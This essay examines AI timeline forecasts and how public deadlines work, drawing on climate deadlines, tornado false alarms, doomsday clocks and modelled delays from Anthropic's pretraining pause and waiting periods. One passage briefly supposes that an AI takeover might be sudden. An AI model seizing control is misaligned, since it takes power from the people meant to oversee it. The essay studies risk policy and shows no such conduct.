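In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They listed their reasons separately, so a reader can reject one and keep the others. For example, someone less impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 than Kokotajlo was can add back the roughly six months he subtracted for it.

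The November update has the same weakness as the original scenario. Its title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland and colleagues give the odds and the condition only in the text, so anyone who shares just the title leaves them out. "After all" also suggests that the project had once promised 2027, an impression it had spent a year trying to correct.

Past failures of prediction matter to someone deciding how far to trust the next date, though Mowshowitz thinks they matter much less than what happens next. Kokotajlo moved his dates later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times by November. A forecaster who responds fully to each piece of news should be about as likely to move a date earlier as later at the next revision. If a coin toss decided the direction of each revision, seven revisions would change direction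 at most once only about one time in nine. Kokotajlo's record is therefore weak evidence that he adjusts too slowly, and that readers could have guessed the direction of some revisions in advance.

In July 2026 the same group published a proposal called *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The two titles don't show that 2040 is a goal, whereas 2027 was a forecast.

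### Twelve years to save the climate

Climate campaigners have had longer to learn the effects of a public deadline. In October 2018 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that if warming continued at the current rate, it would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. Newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to avoid a catastrophe.

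Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace how the climate deadline came about. Governments had agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators turned that aim into a temperature limit, scientists turned the limit into a budget of carbon dioxide that the world could still emit, and others divided the budget by current emissions to get a number of years, which is much easier to grasp than gigatonnes. But the public heard only the early end of the range of dates, and took it as the date of a disaster rather than the date when the temperature might cross a limit governments had chosen.

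The deadline prompted action. Asayama and colleagues connect it with the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. They still consider it self-defeating, partly because politicians under pressure can extend a deadline instead of meeting it. A government can decide that a temporary rise above 1.5°C doesn't count, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which only delays the warming because the carbon dioxide stays in the air. They add that talk of an emergency can serve as an excuse for authoritarian measures, and that people may stop believing climate scientists if the date passes without a visible disaster.

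AI deadlines are even easier to extend than climate deadlines, because AGI has no agreed measure comparable to temperature. A minister who has promised rules before AGI can gain time by adopting a stricter definition of it. Asayama and colleagues also object that a countdown creates an imaginary cliff edge, since climate damage is mostly gradual. This objection is weaker for AI because a takeover might be sudden, though Kokotajlo's examples of political opposition and partisan debate are gradual too.

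The paper makes an argument but does not measure whether anyone lost trust. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, found the paper's reasons fairly conservative and asked why anyone would oppose a temperature target that negotiators and protesters already share. Sou (2019), in *Don't kill climate deadlines*, thought it silly to have to defend deadlines at all, because action needs plans with "timelines and targets, otherwise known as deadlines".

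Sou is right about targets, but a target is a date by which people commit to doing something, while "12 years left" is a claim about when it will be too late. The evidence for targets is better. Audrey Tang, replying to Jacob Coxon's warning in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), points out that investors made managers switch refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol set a date for phasing out the old ones. That date worked because it was law, whereas a campaigner's estimate of the time left puts no legal pressure on a company.

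### When the date passes

In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate negotiations, and six other prominent figures gave the world three years to safeguard the climate. They listed what had to happen by 2020. Jesse Reynolds, an environmental law scholar, checked the list when the time was up, in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020):

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
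|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Climate finance reaches $1 trillion a year | $546 billion in 2018 |
| Global emissions start to fall | Falling, because of the pandemic |

Reynolds found that the world had met none of the specific targets he could check. It met the main goal only by accident, and emissions were already rising again. Under strict scoring, that goal would still count as achieved, which is one more reason to state the condition and the method along with the date.

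He expected supporters to despair, because anyone who believes the deadline has reason to give up once it has passed. He also expected opponents to use the missed date to discredit environmentalists, especially if a new deadline followed. These are a critic's expectations, and he offers no data on how people reacted. People can also despair before a deadline passes. One reader replied to Tang's hopeful article that she was finding it harder and harder to carry on and was trying not to let the fear paralyse her.

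Researchers have measured the effects of false alarms in tornado warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues later surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. People didn't know the rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

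One study measures deaths and the other measures people's own accounts of their behaviour, so both could be right. Neither applies directly to AI. Tornado warnings last less than an hour, take little effort to obey and come from one trusted agency, and people live through many of them. AI deadlines are few and come from rival groups, and acting on them is expensive. A conspicuous miss would probably reduce trust, but nobody knows by how much. The audience for AI warnings may not keep count of misses any better than the residents did.

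Haste has a drawback even when the date turns out to be right. Asayama and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people short of time concentrate better on the urgent problem but neglect the rest. Jurkovic's advice shows both effects. He concludes that a pause may have to come within 6 to 12 months, and advises most people without technical skills to drop work that can't produce results by then. He suggests they lobby AI companies or the government of California instead, and lobby the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

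These priorities are clear, and a deadline of "the end of the decade" would not have produced them. But they favor measures that can be taken quickly, and a law drafted in a few months may be a poor one. Some of his other suggestions would be useful on any timeline, such as better measurements of how far AI research is automated and how companies divide their computing power. A planner who is unsure of the deadline should start with those.

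### Clocks that don't measure time

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known countdown to catastrophe, has no date. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set it at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and moved it to 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026) explains that a board of experts decides each year where the hands should go. The board considers nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and disruptive technologies, including AI. IMD, a business school in Lausanne, started an AI Safety Clock in September 2024, on which midnight stands for AGI that nobody controls. It began at 29 minutes to midnight and stood at 20 a year later.

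Both settings are judgements. Nobody has said what probability 85 seconds stands for, or how much worse 20 minutes is than 29. Extending the trend shows how little the units mean. A straight line through the Doomsday Clock's first and latest settings reaches midnight in 2046, although the hands have moved back as well as forward and stood at 17 minutes in 1991. The same method puts midnight on IMD's clock in late 2027. That date is an artefact of where the school chose to start the clock, and its resemblance to a popular forecast for AGI is a coincidence.

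The experts who set a clock can move it back when things improve, which is one advantage it has over a countdown in weeks. A speaker can fairly cite a clock as evidence that some experts are more worried than they were last year, as long as nobody converts its minutes into a date.

### Warnings that change the outcome

If a warning leads people to act, its forecast can end up looking wrong. Asayama and colleagues note that cutting emissions slows the climate countdown, and that reaching net zero before warming reaches 1.5°C would stop it. Mowshowitz expects AI timelines to lengthen if companies or governments act together. A warning can also shorten the timeline if a company or country takes "two years to superintelligence" as a reason to get there first.

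The condition in the campaigner's statement deals with this. If governments delay AI research by a year and SAR has not arrived by November 2028, the 50% forecast no longer applies, so nobody can count it as a miss. The campaigner could add a second forecast, say 20%, for a world with a slowdown. The difference between the two forecasts is a claim about how much a slowdown would help, which is what a legislator most needs to know.

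The three-month threshold matters because companies announce slowdowns of very different sizes. Without it, a forecaster whose date had passed could point to any brief delay and declare the forecast void.

### What a six-week delay buys

The first test of such a condition came on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted it, and its main purpose is to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

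Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days for the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, which is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks. Amodei measures against the lead over competitors, while Lifland measures against the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Two to three days is far less than the three months in the campaigner's rule, so the forecast still stands.

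Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to develop better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the idea through the AI Futures Project's model (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and Lifland reports the project's own results:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
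|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | SAR: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks; superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | SAR: about 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5–5 months |

Each generation of models is delayed, so the delays add up, but the total is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The agreement between the two analyses adds little evidence because both use the same forecasting model, which had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up the project now believes in. Lifland also stresses that the figures are the middle of wide ranges.

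The modelled delays suggest roughly how much a legislator would gain. If the window has a constant risk of closing and an even chance of lasting 100 weeks, a law that takes 18 months has a 58% chance of being in time. If a 60-day wait puts off all of that risk by 126 days, the law's chance rises to 66%. If the wait puts it off by only two and a half days, the chance rises from 58% by about a tenth of a percentage point.

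Besides adding calendar time, the delay gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks before there is a new model to steal, and a company that has practised a delay may find the next one easier. But Christiano thinks laboratories need much longer than six weeks to fix their security. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time.

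In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait as too small, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Much of this dispute is about lead time. Four months is a useful part of the year or two that Amodei had in mind, but very little of the many years Lifland thinks the work will take.

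### Planning for more than one date

People who can't settle on a date still have to choose what to do. Benjamin Todd, the forecaster who reviewed his own errors, co-founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He asks readers to consider three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. He does not think everyone should bet on the shortest. A new graduate could have much more influence after some years of training, while a senior official may lose theirs.

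The same forecast can lead to different choices, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a graduate who starts work on AI risk immediately does 1 unit of good in any scenario, while one who trains for four years first does 4 units, or none if the shortest scenario comes true. Training is better unless the shortest scenario has a probability above 75%. Now suppose an official does 10 units of good by acting now, or 12 by retraining for four years first, but again none if the shortest scenario comes true. Acting now is better for the official if that probability is above about 17%.

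At even odds, then, the graduate should train and the official should act, but the figures leave out a good deal. AI might make the graduate's new skills worthless even in a slower scenario. Todd also believes that many people can move into useful jobs within months, which would narrow the gap between the two options.

An organisation can have different members prepare for different scenarios, which one person can't do. Jurkovic forecasts even odds of superintelligence by early 2028. His advice looks one-sided for an individual who shares that forecast, because superintelligence is just as likely to come later, when the work people had dropped would have been useful. The advice is more reasonable for a whole field. He thinks most people without technical skills are working on projects that can't produce results within a year, so the field could move many of them and still have others preparing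 for a slower future.

A plan can also include a date for reconsidering the choice. Suppose the graduate shares the campaigner's forecast and treats SAR by November 2028 as the shortest scenario. At a probability of 50%, training is the better choice, because the graduate's threshold for starting work is 75%. If a leading company stops hiring programmers by the end of June 2027, the probability rises to 80% and the graduate leaves the course to start work. If no leading company does, it falls to 40% and the graduate stays.
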